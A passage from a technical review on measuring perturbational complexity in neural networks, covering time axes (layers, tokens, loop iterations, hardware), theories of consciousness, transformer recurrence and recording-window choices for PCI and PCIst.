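- Layers that expand the number of dimensions weakened errors, and layers that reduce it amplified them.

These findings concern damage to the final answer, so they do not give a curve of the response over time. The program also only simulates faults, by changing numbers in software after a layer has computed them, and it times each fault by layer and token. Even hardware engineers have found computational steps more useful than nanoseconds for studying what a fault does to a model. *Analysis of LLM Vulnerability to GPU Soft Errors* (2026) works at the lower level of individual GPU instructions.

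Most faults barely affect a model, but a few severely damage it. *Rotated Robustness* (2026) reports 500 trials on OPT-125M, a small language model, in which each bit of the eligible weights had a 3 in 10,000 chance of flipping. In most trials, the model predicted text almost as well as before, but in 26 trials (5.2%) its perplexity, a measure of how badly it predicts text, rose above 100. Each trial could flip many bits, but the researchers replayed the faults from some of the worst trials one at a time and found single bits that could cause the collapse alone. An average over all 500 trials would describe neither the typical outcome nor the catastrophic one, so a protocol that uses random flips should report the whole distribution.

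An evoked response can also help locate a fault. *BitFlipScope* (Karamat, 2025) compares the internal states of a corrupted model with those of a clean copy to find the damaged region. The method relies on the order of computation, since states that do not depend on the corrupted weights should still match.

### Chips that keep the model's time

Neuromorphic chips imitate the organisation of a nervous system. Many small circuits, each representing a neuron, work in parallel and communicate through brief signals like neural spikes. In some designs, the circuit's physical behaviour replaces the computation of the neuron model's equations. *Neuromorphic Correlates of Artificial Consciousness* (Ulhaq, 2024) describes a ferroelectric capacitor whose polarisation builds up under short voltage pulses and then relaxes, much as the voltage across a neuron's membrane does.

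In such a circuit, the decay that an experimenter measures with a clock is the decay in the model. Physical and model time may run at different speeds, but the design fixes the ratio between them. If the circuits run 1,000 times faster than the neurons they represent, a 300-millisecond response takes 300 microseconds, and the conversion holds for every neuron on the chip. On a GPU, the ratio can change whenever another user sends a request. Digital neuromorphic chips may fall between these two cases, because some update their neurons in steps, which can take longer when there are more spikes to process.

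A chip with analogue neurons would also restore much of what makes PCI workable in a brain. Electrical noise would supply a fluctuating baseline, and the pulse could be a brief current into a few neurons. Whether the response ends would depend on the network the chip runs.

Ulhaq proposes combining neuromorphic hardware, brain simulation, IIT and PCI in one framework for studying artificial consciousness. The paper contains no measurements from a chip and does not establish that the PCI values separating conscious from unconscious people would apply to one. A neuromorphic circuit built to copy the cortex might score high simply because it copies the dynamics that PCI detects.

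Marshall and colleagues propose a more specific plan using integrated information instead of PCI. They want to model a neuromorphic computer, program it to simulate a small target system, and compare the causal structures of the two. They name BrainScaleS, a European neuromorphic platform, as a practical place to run such simulations. The chip might have little causal structure, a rich structure unrelated to the target's, or one that resembles the target's. The absence of bottlenecks makes a rich structure more plausible than in an ordinary computer, but it also makes the causal structure much harder to calculate. The team is therefore developing approximations, which it will first test on systems small enough for exact calculation.

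### Spreading between circuits that models share

On the hardware axis, a response spreads when a change in one circuit alters the voltage or timing of another, so it can extend beyond the network. If a bit flips in a weight just loaded for a batch of 32 conversations, all 32 can change, although no information normally passes between them. A flip in a number that belongs to one conversation will usually leave the values in the other 31 unchanged. Two faults a fraction of a millimetre apart can therefore affect very different numbers of models or users.

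Large models often run across several chips, so a pulse may have to cross a cable to get from one layer to the next, while an unrelated program on the first chip is much closer to where the pulse started. Physical distance is therefore a poor measure of how closely two states are connected in the network.

Some of this influence changes only the timing. Suppose a pulse leads one model to write 900 tokens instead of 300. The server keeps that conversation in memory longer, so a new request may have to wait for space. A recording in milliseconds would show the pulse delaying another user's answer, even if every number in that answer's computation stayed the same.

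## Which time axis suits which question

A network's mathematics doesn't determine a single time axis, so the experimenter has to choose one to suit the question. Studying how a network recognises a cat in a picture requires a different axis from testing whether a disturbance changes a network's behaviour a thousand words later. Some theories of consciousness narrow the choice further because they require a response to follow a particular course, such as returning to where it began.

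### Four questions for one pulse

To study how a network processes one input, an experimenter can count time in layers. In *Examining the causal structures of deep neural networks using information theory*, Mattsson, Michaud and Hoel (2020) replaced one layer's activity with random noise and measured how much the next layer's activity revealed about that noise, a quantity they call effective information. For a single connection into a neuron with an S-shaped response, effective information peaked at a weight of about 2.72. At much larger weights, the neuron was nearly always fully on or fully off, so many different disturbances had the same effect. During training, effective information changed most while the network's errors were falling fastest. Each measurement covers only the step from one layer to the next, so the method works even though each layer runs only once.

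The choice of time axis matters if the question is whether activity returns to the units it came from. This can happen only if the same units exist at more than one step, as they do in a recurrent network or a looped transformer. Each layer of an ordinary transformer has its own units, so activity can't return to earlier ones as it passes through the layers.

Testing whether information stays available to the whole system requires a time axis long enough to try several uses of the information at several delays. An experimenter could inject a concept into a language model and then, after 10, 50 and 200 tokens of fixed text, ask the model to name the concept, compare it with another, or pick a sentence that fits it. If the injection affects only one of these tasks, the information has lasted without becoming generally available.

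To find out whether later behaviour changes, the experimenter should let the network write its own text, or let an agent choose its own actions. A changed word is then part of the result, though it would be a source of error in a fixed-text design.

These questions can have different answers for the same network. In the grid-world experiment, the agent with a shared workspace had the least complex response, but noise in its workspace clearly harmed its behaviour.

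### Activity that comes back

The neuroscientist Victor Lamme developed recurrent processing theory mainly to explain conscious vision. When light reaches the eye, a first sweep of activity runs up through the visual areas of the brain and extracts features such as edges and colours. According to the theory, this sweep is unconscious, and conscious seeing begins only when higher visual areas send signals back to lower ones and the exchange produces an organised scene, with objects separated from their background.

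Part of the evidence comes from masking, in which a second image shown just after a brief first one keeps people from seeing the first. Masking and magnetic stimulation experiments both indicate that the first sweep of activity through the primary visual cortex is not enough for conscious vision. According to the theory, feedback within the visual areas may be sufficient without the prefrontal cortex.

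The theory would therefore be supported if a lower area responded, then a higher area, and then the lower area again because of feedback from the higher one. A second response in the lower area is weak evidence alone, since it could be left over from the first. In a network, an experimenter can check by holding the feedback from the upper layers at its values from the clean run. If the second response disappears, the feedback caused it.

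Loop iterations suit this test well, because a disturbance that reaches the top of a looped transformer's block returns to the bottom at the next iteration. Activity can also return in a recurrent network with one fully connected layer, but that network has no higher and lower areas to compare. In stacked recurrent layers, each layer keeps its own state from step to step, but in the usual design the upper layers never send activity to the lower ones. With fixed inputs, a pulse to layer 20 can persist there for a thousand steps without reaching layer 5. An experimenter who recorded only layer 20 could mistake this persistence for feedback.

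Even a clear return of activity would satisfy only part of recurrent processing theory. *Consciousness in Artificial Intelligence* (Butlin, Long and colleagues, 2023) translates several theories of consciousness into 14 properties to look for in AI systems. Two come from recurrent processing theory: recurrence in the modules that handle input, and organised, integrated representations of what those modules perceive. A time course bears on the recurrence, but to test for organised representations, an experimenter would have to examine what the returning activity represents.

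### Activity that reaches everything

In global workspace theory, the important event happens later and involves more of the brain. Specialised processes compete for access to the workspace, and the winning information becomes available to all of them. Bernard Baars introduced the theory in 1988, and Stanislas Dehaene and colleagues developed a neuronal version. In their version, a strong enough representation triggers ignition, a spread of activity sustained by feedback loops. Studies that support the theory find this widespread activity about 250 to 300 milliseconds after a stimulus.

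In a network, the corresponding response would stay local after a weak pulse and spread abruptly to many modules after a slightly stronger one. To test for this threshold, an experimenter needs to vary the pulse strength while holding the text fixed. When a language model generates its own text, a single changed word also produces a sudden, widespread difference, which would look like ignition even if the network had no workspace.

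Butlin and colleagues divide the theory into four conditions. The first two, specialised modules and a workspace with limited capacity, can hold in a purely feedforward network, where many modules could feed a narrow layer that then feeds the output. The third, broadcast, requires the workspace to send information back to the modules, including those that process the input. The fourth is that the state of the workspace helps select what enters it next, so that the system can call on one module after another. An experimenter using the layer axis can see information converge on a bottleneck but cannot see it broadcast back to the modules that supplied it.

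Butlin and colleagues reject the view that a transformer's residual stream is the workspace and its attention heads are the modules, even though every layer reads from the stream and writes to it. If each module belongs to one layer, what it writes reaches only the modules above it, so the broadcast is not global. If a module extends over many layers, nothing separates it from the stream. They also doubt that the stream is a bottleneck, because it is as wide as the network's input. The Perceiver, which repeatedly takes data into a small central store, comes closer, but its input modules generally receive nothing back from the store.

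A test of workspace theory therefore needs a time axis on which both the workspace and the modules have values at every step. Recurrent steps and loop iterations provide this if the design contains a workspace.

### What recordings from people showed

*Adversarial testing of global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness* (Ferrante, Gorska-Klimowska and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest direct test of such time courses in people. Supporters of both theories and neutral researchers agreed on the predictions in advance. Neutral teams then collected and analysed data from 256 participants, using brain scanning, magnetic recordings from outside the head or, in people with epilepsy, electrodes inside the skull.

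The participants looked at faces, objects, letters and letter-like symbols, each for 0.5, 1.0 or 1.5 seconds. The duration varied because the theories predict different responses to it. Integrated information theory predicts activity in the back of the cortex for as long as the experience lasts. Workspace theory predicts a burst in the prefrontal cortex 0.3 to 0.5 seconds after the picture appears and another after it disappears. Between the bursts, the brain would hold the information in a silent form, even though the person still sees the picture.

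| Prediction | Theory | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Activity at the back of the cortex lasts as long as the picture | Integrated information | Found at 25 of 657 electrodes |
| Prefrontal bursts follow both the start and the end of the picture | Workspace | 123 of 655 electrodes responded to the start; none showed the predicted pair |
| Areas at the back of the cortex stay synchronised while the picture is visible | Integrated information | Synchrony was brief |
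| Prefrontal and category-selective areas synchronise briefly | Workspace | Not found with the planned measure; found with an exploratory one |

A classifier using electrode recordings from the back of the cortex could tell faces from objects with more than 95% accuracy for roughly as long as the picture was visible. Its accuracy with recordings from the prefrontal cortex was about 70%, and only from about 0.2 to 0.4 seconds. Information about which way a face was turned faded from the back of the cortex after 0.5 seconds, although the face was still in view, which counts against integrated information theory.

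The missing burst when the picture vanished is the more serious problem for workspace theory. Weak recordings are an unlikely explanation, because the same prefrontal sites had responded strongly when the picture appeared, and other parts of the brain did respond when it vanished. A looser search found one prefrontal electrode that responded at both moments, but at 0.15 seconds, earlier than the theory predicts. The failure of integrated information theory's synchrony prediction is less decisive, because only 12 electrodes lay in the early visual areas needed for that comparison.

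*Beyond Cortical Signatures* draws its main lesson about the measurements, and notes that supporters of workspace theory have published their own interpretation of the data. Several theories make the same prediction about the prefrontal cortex, so a time course that matches it would not favor one of them over the others. Gibbons, McBride and colleagues (2026) have published a protocol for comparing the two theories in mice and non-human primates.

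These results are a reason not to use a pair of bursts as the mark of a workspace in a network protocol, because the experiment did not find that pattern in people who clearly saw the pictures. The 0.3-second delay also does not convert into a number of layers or tokens. The experiment tested the theories' predictions about where and when activity occurs in a brain, but not their mathematical or computational core.

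The design is easier to reuse than the numbers. A response can't track the duration of a single pulse, but an experimenter could apply a constant disturbance for 50, 100 or 150 steps and see whether the response ends when the disturbance does, marks its start and end, or does neither. Silent storage, in which information is held without visible activity, also has a close parallel in a transformer's cache, so a quiet stretch in a recording does not show that the information is gone.

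### Whether a transformer sends anything back

When the text is fixed, the effect of a pulse in a transformer moves up through the layers and forward through the text, but never down to lower layers. A pulse after layer 20 can affect layer 5 only by changing a generated token, which the network then processes from the first layer. People disagree about whether that counts as recurrence.

Shardlow and Przybyła argue that it does not, in response to claims made in 2022 that LaMDA, a Google chatbot, was sentient. In their account, each forward pass is tightly connected inside but sends only a single word to the next pass. They compare this to two people in conversation, who exchange words without forming one shared consciousness. For a single pass, they use an argument from integrated information theory. Outside input fully determines the first layer, so that layer cannot belong to a conscious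 whole. The same reasoning then excludes the second layer, and each later layer in turn.

The reply from cached states is that successive passes share far more than a word. *LLMs as High-Dimensional Nonlinear Autoregressive Models with Attention* (2026) treats the cache as the network's state and writes generation as

S_{t+1} = T(S_t, x_{t+1})

Here S_t is the cache after t tokens, x_{t+1} is the next token, and T is the fixed rule that the trained network applies. This has the form of a recurrent update. *On the Multi-Index, Multi-Rate, and Multi-Phase Dynamics of Decoder-Only Language Models* (2026) likewise argues that the cache is an internal state in the classical sense, not just a way to save time. A token from a vocabulary of 100,000 carries at most about 17 bits, but it adds 262,144 numbers to the cache if the model has 32 layers and stores a key and a value of 4,096 numbers each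 at every layer.

When a model keeps its cache, its passes share more than a word. In an undisturbed run, the network could recompute the cached numbers from the text, but after a pulse the text is no longer enough. When Fonseca Rivera's trained model named an injected concept, the preceding words did not identify it, so the cache must have carried the information.

The cache doesn't carry information from higher layers to lower ones. The formula in *Beyond Speedup* (2026) shows that each layer reads only the keys and values stored for that layer, which were computed from the output of the layer below. Later tokens add entries without rewriting old ones. With fixed text, a chain of influence in a 32-layer model can therefore pass through at most 32 layers, whether the text has 10 tokens or 10,000. In a recurrent network, the chain grows with every step. The cache gives a transformer memory,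 which is enough for a long response, but it doesn't provide the feedback that recurrent processing theory requires.

Generated tokens form a loop, because the last layer influences each word and that word is then fed to the first layer. But as with the lesions to GPT-2-medium, the layers below the pulse get back only what any copy of the network would get from the same words.

*The New AI Consciousness Paper*, an essay on the blog Astral Codex Ten, calls transformers purely feedforward and describes the feedback through their output as only simulated. *Initial results of the Digital Consciousness Model* (2026) describes a more generous view, on which any structured feedback counts, whatever its content, including repeated processing of data that the system generated itself. A model that rereads its own reasoning might then qualify.

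In *Superficial Consciousness Hypothesis for Autoregressive Transformers*, Miyanishi and Mitani (2024) use a version of integrated information that needs a state that changes over time. They found no recursive computation inside the transformer, so they used the sampled token as the state, which makes the measure depend on the token loop. They call the result superficial because the token leaves the network and re-enters as input, and because the sampling program can be detached from the transformer without damaging either. Their derivation also shows that, when the measure is large, it mostly depends on how well the earlier text predicts the next token. A score on this time axis can therefore reflect the predictability of the text and little of the network's internal organisation.

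Butlin and colleagues use a weaker condition than feedback wiring, called algorithmic recurrence. A network meets this condition if it repeatedly applies the same operations to their own earlier results, even if the program runs them as a series of layers with shared weights. Ordinary recurrent networks qualify, and by this definition looped transformers should too. A standard transformer's forward pass does not, because each layer has its own weights and runs once.

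The group returned to the subject in 2025 with *Identifying Indicators of Consciousness in AI Systems*. According to the Astral Codex Ten essay, this article sets out the theories, while the verdict on current systems comes from the 2023 report. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) repeats the assessment that a transformer's forward pass is not recurrent, and adds that older recurrent networks are recurrent only in a limited sense. The objection applies to transformers, not to language models in general. *Could a Large Language Model be Conscious?* (2023) notes that most language models were recurrent until a few years earlier.

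The essay suggests that Mamba probably satisfies recurrent processing theory. Mamba has algorithmic recurrence, which meets the weak condition. But its layers are stacked in the usual way, so with fixed text nothing passes from upper layers to lower ones, and it lacks the downward signals that Lamme's account of vision describes.

Butlin and colleagues also want recurrence because human experience seems continuous, and a system must retain information about the past and use it in the present to represent change. This argument supports a need for memory more directly than a need for feedback, and a transformer's cache provides memory. They also consider the objection that a network working in separate passes, perhaps weeks apart, could not have continuous experience. They reply that people with severe amnesia seem to have brief, disconnected experiences, and they cite the theory that ordinary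 experience is a rapid series of static snapshots. A recording whose axis is tokens would not show a pause between passes anyway.

### Turning steps into layers

The distinction between recurrent and feedforward networks is less firm than this dispute suggests. An engineer can "unroll" a recurrent network of 100 units that runs for 10 steps into a feedforward network with 10 layers of 100 units. Every layer has the same weights, and each step's input goes to the corresponding layer. Layer 7 then computes exactly what the recurrent network computed at step 7, so unrolling converts one time axis, the step number, into another, the layer number.

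In 2019, Doerig and colleagues used this equivalence to make the unfolding argument. It challenges any theory that ties consciousness to recurrent wiring as such, including integrated information theory and a strict reading of recurrent processing theory. Scientists infer what people are conscious of from their reports and behavior, and a recurrent network and its feedforward counterpart would give the same reports in every experiment. So either reports are good evidence and the theory is wrong that only one of the networks is conscious, or they are not and no experiment of this kind can support the theory.

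In *Same behavior, different mechanism*, He, Wu and colleagues (2026) made the equivalence exact for small, noisy networks. They compared a recurrent network of four units with a feedforward chain. Both turn inputs into outputs with identical probabilities, so recording only inputs and outputs cannot distinguish them, however many trials are run. Yet the recurrent network has 0.28 bits of integrated information and the chain has none. They also proved that every recurrent network has a feedforward counterpart with the same input-output probabilities for any chosen number of steps.

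One way to address this is to record units inside the network. In the same example, recording a single interior unit gave odds of 20 to 1 in favour of the correct network after about 17 trials, and recording all four units did so after about four. But with one of the four units unrecorded, networks whose integrated information differed by as much as 1.13 bits produced identical data. In five-unit networks with two hidden units, even very long recordings left about a third of the integrated information value undetermined. Setting one hidden unit to a chosen state removed the ambiguity, so a pulse can reveal something about a mechanism that passive recording cannot.

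However, looking inside a network can establish only which mechanism it has, not which mechanism is conscious. Researchers trust PCI because it agrees with what people report when they are awake or after they wake up. Nobody has a comparable check for a network and its twin, because their reports would match.

Supporters of integrated information theory accept that two systems can behave identically but differ in consciousness, as Findlay and colleagues argued using a simulated computer. They start from the features of experience and do not treat behaviour as the final test, so the unfolding argument will not persuade someone who shares that starting point.

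Butlin and colleagues avoid the problem by requiring only algorithmic recurrence, which the unrolled network also has. They report that Lamme told them recurrent processing theory can be read this way, although some of his arguments suggest a biological mechanism instead. The equivalence also has practical limits, because the unrolled network has 1,000 units instead of 100, stops after ten steps, and needs 100 more units for each further step.

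A pulse experiment with internal recordings can distinguish a recurrent network from the feedforward chain that He and colleagues built, which works differently inside, but not from a literal unrolling of the network. A pulse to unit 5 at step 3 of the recurrent network corresponds to a pulse to the copy of unit 5 in layer 3 of the unrolled one, and every later value matches. A lesion could distinguish these two, because disabling unit 5 in the recurrent network removes it from all ten steps, while disabling one copy in the unrolled network leaves the other nine working.

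The complexity score depends on how the experimenter matches the copies of each unit. If all ten copies of unit 5 share one row of the matrix, the unrolled network has the same PCI as the original. If each copy has its own row, the matrix has 1,000 rows with one value in each, and the calculation no longer makes sense. The same numbers can be described as a response that "returns to unit 5" or one that "moves on to the next layer". An experimenter who reports a return should therefore explain what makes a unit at one step the same unit at the next, whether that is shared weights, a persistent state or a physical component.

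### Questions and axes

The table applies to a single, well-controlled pulse. It includes a row for physical time because, in integrated information theory, the relevant update length is the one at which the machine itself is most integrated.

| Question | Axis that fits | Inference the axis does not allow |
|---|---|---|
| How does the network process one input? | Layer depth | That activity persists or returns, since each layer runs once and the residual stream copies differences forward |
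| Does activity return to the units it came from? | Loop iterations, or recurrent steps in a network whose later units feed earlier ones | That the hardware contains feedback loops, since an unrolled network gives the same values |
| Does a strong enough pulse spread suddenly to every module? | Recurrent steps or loop iterations, with the workspace and the modules both recorded | That a step corresponds to a number of milliseconds, or that a widespread response is a complex one |
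| Does information stay available for later use? | Tokens with fixed text, or recurrent steps | That lower layers can use it, or that a quiet recording means it has gone |
| Does later behaviour change? | Tokens in a free-running run, or an agent's actions | That the pulse lasted inside the network, since the text or the surroundings may have carried the effect |
| How integrated is the physical machine? | Hardware updates of the length the theory selects | That another machine running the same network would give the same answer |

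## Setting the recording window and checking that the result survives other choices

After choosing a time axis, an experimenter still has to decide when to give the pulse, how many steps to record, how far apart to space them, and what to compare the response with. Each decision can change a complexity score even when the network's computation stays the same. Brain researchers face similar decisions, and some of their tests also apply to neural networks.

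### When to give the pulse

A recording should include some activity from before the pulse. *Cortico-thalamo-cortical interactions modulate electrically evoked EEG responses in mice* compared the 800 milliseconds after an electrical pulse with the 800 milliseconds before it. In a language model, placing the pulse after a few hundred tokens of text gives a similar baseline along the token axis. Along the layer axis, each layer added to the baseline leaves one fewer for the response, so a pulse after layer 13 of a 26-layer network leaves only 13 layers for the response.

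Relying on a single onset is risky because the response depends on which layer and token receive the pulse. Luick pulsed every token of a sequence in turn, in separate runs, and averaged the responses at each distance from the pulse. Such an average becomes less reliable at long distances because fewer pulses contribute to it. In a sequence of 128 tokens, 65 pulses contribute at a distance of 63 tokens, but only one does at a distance of 127.

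Pulses at different depths also need comparable strengths. The residual stream usually grows with depth, so a vector that is a strong pulse at layer 5 may be a weak one at layer 50. *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection* multiplies the injected vector by the typical length of the stream at that layer, so one setting gives the same relative strength at any depth.

An intervention that never stops has an onset, but there is no period after it in which to record the response. *Unveiling the Reasoning Process of Large Language Models* (2026) removes a layer's contribution throughout generation in one test. In another, it examines whether information the layer wrote while processing the prompt still influences later tokens. The second test is closer to a pulse because the intervention is limited to the prompt and the network runs undisturbed afterward.

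The response window should start one step after the pulse, because the pulsed step contains the experimenter's change. Brain researchers have a similar problem with electrical artefacts. In *General Anesthesia Disrupts Complex Cortical Dynamics in Response to Intracranial Electrical Stimulation* (2021), Arena, Comolatti and colleagues cut out the first 5 milliseconds of their recordings from rats and filled the gap by interpolation.

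### How many steps to record

In the same rats, a recording of only the first 80 milliseconds after the pulse would have suggested that the anaesthetic propofol made no difference to complexity. Arena and colleagues measured complexity in windows of 100 milliseconds, moving the window forward 20 milliseconds at a time. Awake and anaesthetised rats had similar scores at first, but the scores separated from 80 milliseconds after the pulse and stayed apart until about 620 milliseconds. The awake rats' scores peaked at about 210 milliseconds.

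In the mice, a pulse deep in the cortex set off a brief burst of firing, then a silence of about 130 milliseconds, then a second burst. Someone who stopped recording during the silence would have concluded that the response was over. Wang, Niu and colleagues (2022) found in *Application of Fast Perturbational Complexity Index to the Diagnosis and Prognosis* that a 300-millisecond recording worked best in people, with the most useful part between 101 and 300 milliseconds. The best window therefore varies with the species and the method, so there is no standard length to use for a neural network.

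Recording for too long is also a problem, because it fills the matrix with zeros. Suppose a response on 60 channels lasts 26 steps before the network falls silent, 30% of the entries in those steps are 1, and they break into 65 patterns. If the program lays the entries end to end one step at a time, all the silence comes at the end and adds about one pattern.

| Steps recorded | Entries equal to 1 | PCI |
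|---|---|---|
| 26 | 30% | 0.50 |
| 52 | 15% | 0.40 |
| 104 | 7.5% | 0.35 |
| 260 | 3% | 0.30 |

The response is the same in every row, but the index falls from the range Casali's team measured in waking people to the range they measured in unconscious people.

A plot of the index against window length shows whether the window is too short or too long. If the curve is still rising at the last step, the window is too short. If the curve has peaked and begun to fall, the later steps are mostly silence. The safest place to end the window is on a flat stretch, where moving the end by a few steps barely changes the index. The experimenter has to recalculate the number of entries and the share of ones for each window length. If the normalisation stays at its value for the longest window, the curve can only rise or level off, which hides the dilution caused by silent steps.

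It is best to choose the window in pilot runs and then use the same one for every condition. Picking the most favourable window for each condition would exaggerate the differences between conditions.

On the layer axis, the window cannot extend past the final layer, so the curve may still be rising when the window ends. Pulses after layers 5, 10 and 15 of a 26-layer network leave 21, 16 and 11 layers, so a fair comparison uses only the first 11 layers after each pulse. Calculating the index with and without the final layers would show how much they affect it. *Probing the Embedding Space of Transformers via Minimal Token Perturbations* (2025) replaced single tokens with close substitutes in a 12-layer BERT model and found that the average difference grew with depth, except at the last layer. In Luick's recordings from Gemma, the response instead rose sharply in the last two layers.

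When the network generates its own text, the difference between runs may never fall to zero, because the runs go on processing different words. The index can then level off at a value that reflects the difference between two unrelated texts. Marking the first changed token on the plot and scoring the steps before it separately helps distinguish this effect from the earlier response.

### An index that tolerates a change of sampling rate

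For a brain recording, the spacing between steps is the sampling interval, and researchers can test whether it matters. The best-documented test used a newer form of the index, the state-transition version or PCIst, which counts changes in the response instead of compressing a matrix of zeros and ones. The calculation has four stages:

1. Principal component analysis combines the channels into a few independent signals that together account for at least 99% of the response's strength. The program discards any signal that barely exceeds the activity before the pulse.
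2. For each remaining signal, the program measures how far apart its values are at every pair of moments. It then sets a threshold distance and counts how often the signal crosses between "near" and "far". Each crossing is a state transition.
3. The program does the same for the activity before the pulse, multiplies that average count by 1.2, and subtracts it from the average count for the response. It tries many thresholds, keeps the largest difference, and multiplies it by the number of samples in the response.
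4. It adds the results for all the signals.

A high score therefore requires several independent signals that each keep changing state. In 382 recordings from 108 healthy people, the score averaged 47.9 during wakefulness and 14.2 during dreamless sleep or anaesthesia.

The developers of PCIst then reduced the sampling rate from 725 to 200 samples a second. The average scores did not change significantly, and the area under the classification curve, where 1 means the index separates the two groups perfectly, stayed at 0.998. Wang and colleagues report that PCIst also works at 250 samples a second.

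PCIst passed partly because the developers had filtered out frequencies above 45 hertz. Slightly more than 90 samples a second are enough to describe such a signal completely, so reducing the recordings to 200 samples a second discarded only redundant samples. The test shows that the score does not depend on how many redundant samples a recording contains.

PCIst's developers caution that it may count a regular rhythm as complex, so it suits only short responses that die away. A state-space model whose state rotates, or a loop that settles into an orbit, could score high for that reason. PCIst also has no upper limit, and its values depend on the recording. With 8 electrodes instead of 60, waking scores fell by 27.8% on average. *Nonequilibrium brain dynamics elicited as the origin of perturbative complexity* used a version of PCIst on simulated brains and found average scores of 130 for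 models of healthy people and 116 for models of unresponsive patients. Both are far above the human waking average, so a cut-off from one setup cannot classify results from another.

### Looking for finer steps in a network

The only points to sample between one layer and the next are the stages of the computation, which do different jobs. Recording after each stage, as Luick did, is the closest thing to a higher sampling rate. Keeping only the recordings at the end of each layer would move Gemma's jumps from steps 13 and 45 to steps 14 and 46, and would hide the fact that attention caused them.

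Tokens are also hard to subdivide. A program can sometimes split the same text into shorter tokens, which gives more steps, but the network then receives different input and may respond differently. Dropping every second token from the recording could remove a response that lasts only one token, and no filter guarantees that the dropped tokens were redundant.

A state-space layer is an exception, because its equation is defined in continuous time. The experimenter can replace one step of size Δ with two steps of size Δ/2 and supply the same input to both. If the program uses the exact solution for a constant input, the state after both half-steps equals the state after the original step, and the state after the first half-step is the solution at the midpoint. The layers above should still receive only the output at the end of the full step.

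For the other axes, the useful part of the brain test is the principle that redundant samples should not change the result. An experimenter can deliberately add redundant steps to a network.

### Adding layers that do nothing

*LLaMA Pro* and *LEMON* describe ways to make a trained transformer deeper without changing its output. These methods are meant to prepare a model for further training, but they can also be used to test a complexity index.

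*LLaMA Pro* (2024) copies some of a model's blocks and, in each copy, sets the final matrix of both the attention stage and the feed-forward stage to zero. Each stage then adds zero to the residual stream, so the stream passes through the new block unchanged. The paper expands a 32-block model to 40 blocks by inserting one such block after every four original blocks. For transformers that normalise each stage's output before adding it to the stream, *LEMON* (2023) sets the weights and bias of that normalisation to zero in each added layer, so the layer adds nothing. For transformers that normalise the stream after the addition, the method is more complicated, and an added layer can still rescale the stream.

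Now suppose an experimenter inserts an empty block after every block of a 26-layer network and gives the same pulse at the same place. The network computes the same function as before, but a recording after each block contains every column twice. With 60 channels, the number of entries rises from 1,560 to 3,120. The share of ones stays the same, so the entropy H cancels when one index is divided by the other. If the number of patterns also stays the same, the ratio of the new index to the old one is

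(log₂3,120 / 3,120) ÷ (log₂1,560 / 1,560) = 11.61 / (2 × 10.61) ≈ 0.55

A score of 0.50 would drop to 0.27 even though the response had not changed. On the same assumption, expanding 32 blocks to 40, as in *LLaMA Pro*, would reduce the index to about 82% of its original value. Repetition can create some new patterns, which would make the drop smaller.

The experimenter can do this calculation by copying columns in the data file, but inserting real blocks also tests the code that delivers the pulse and records the states.

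The same effect can influence comparisons between laboratories and between models. If one laboratory records Gemma after each layer and another records it after each stage, the second laboratory's matrix has twice as many columns. If the extra columns closely resemble their neighbours, the second laboratory will get a lower score from the same network. For the same reason, a deeper model whose layers each make smaller changes could score lower than a shallower one.

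Deleting repeated columns before compression would undo the effect of the empty blocks. It would also delete any period in which the network really held its state, so it is a poor fix for recurrent networks.

The repetition affects PCIst less. If every step before and after the pulse appears twice, there are four times as many pairs of moments but only twice as many transitions, so the average halves. PCIst multiplies that average by the number of samples, which has doubled, so the score stays the same apart from small effects at the edges. The two changes don't cancel if only some steps repeat, as with one empty block after every four, because the repeated steps then count more than the others.

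### Exchanging channels and steps

*Spatiotemporal brain complexity quantifies consciousness outside of perturbation paradigms* describes flattening the matrix into a single sequence before calculating PCI. The sequence can list every time step of one channel before moving to the next channel, or every channel at one time step before moving to the next step. Both sequences contain the same zeros and ones but can break into different numbers of patterns.

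Take four channels that all follow the same course over six steps: 1, 1, 0, 1, 0, 0. Read one channel at a time, the matrix becomes

110100 110100 110100 110100

This breaks into four patterns: 1, 10, 100 and one long repeating stretch. Read one step at a time, it becomes

1111 1111 0000 1111 0000 0000

This sequence breaks into five pieces: 1, 11111110, 0001, 11100000 and 000. Half the entries are ones in both cases, so the index differs only because of the reading order. The table also shows what happens when every step appears twice.

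| Matrix | One channel at a time | One step at a time |
|---|---|---|
| 4 channels, 6 steps | 4 patterns, PCI 0.76 | 5 patterns, PCI 0.96 |
| The same with every step repeated | 6 patterns, PCI 0.70 | 5 patterns, PCI 0.58 |

Reading by step gives a higher score than the other reading order for the original matrix, but a lower score for the version with repeated steps. The matrix is far too small for the scores to mean anything by themselves, but two laboratories that used different reading orders could disagree about which of two networks has the more complex response.

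For some recordings, changing the time axis only changes the order in which the program reads the matrix. Suppose an experimenter records one number, such as the size of the response, for each layer and token position. If layers are treated as time, the token positions are the channels, and switching the time axis to tokens makes the layers the channels. This transposes the matrix without changing its number of entries or its share of ones. Any difference in PCI between the two axes therefore comes from the reading order and gives no further information about the network.

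PCIst changes more under the exchange because it treats channels and steps differently. In the example, the four channels combine into one signal that changes state several times. After the exchange, each of the six new channels holds a constant value over four steps, so there are no transitions.

The order of the channels also affects the score. Casali's team sorted the rows of their matrix by total activity. Neurons and residual-stream numbers have no natural order, so an experimenter should either sort the rows by a stated rule or shuffle them many times and report the spread of scores.

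### What to compare the response with

After subtracting a clean run, an experimenter still needs a threshold for deciding which differences count. Repeating the clean run cannot provide one, because the repeats differ by rounding error at most.

The network's ordinary variation gives a more useful threshold. The experimenter could measure how much each channel varies over the steps before the pulse, or how much it changes when the prompt is reworded slightly. A response that exceeds the effect of rewording is large relative to this ordinary variation. The experimenter could also apply pulses of the same strength in random directions. If the original response exceeds the responses to those pulses, it is specific to the chosen direction.

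A threshold based only on the response itself is weak. *Strength-dependent perturbation of whole-brain model working in different regimes* drove pairs of regions in a simulated brain with a periodic force for 600 steps, stopped the force, and recorded 200 more steps of 0.72 seconds each. An entry counted as 1 if a region's activity was more than two standard deviations above its own average. If activity were normally distributed, about 2% of entries would pass that test even if the force had no lasting effect. The study therefore compared the resulting PCI with the value from simulations without the force, which makes its scores informative.

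Arena and colleagues tested their threshold on recordings that contained no response. For each real recording, they made 16 false ones by choosing two half-second segments well away from any pulse and labelling one as the baseline and the other as the response. Such a pair should score zero, so they raised the minimum signal-to-noise ratio until the median false score was zero. This happened at 1.8, compared with the 1.1 used in the human studies. The same test works on a network that has run for long enough. If two stretches of a clean run produce a substantial score, the procedure is measuring ordinary processing.

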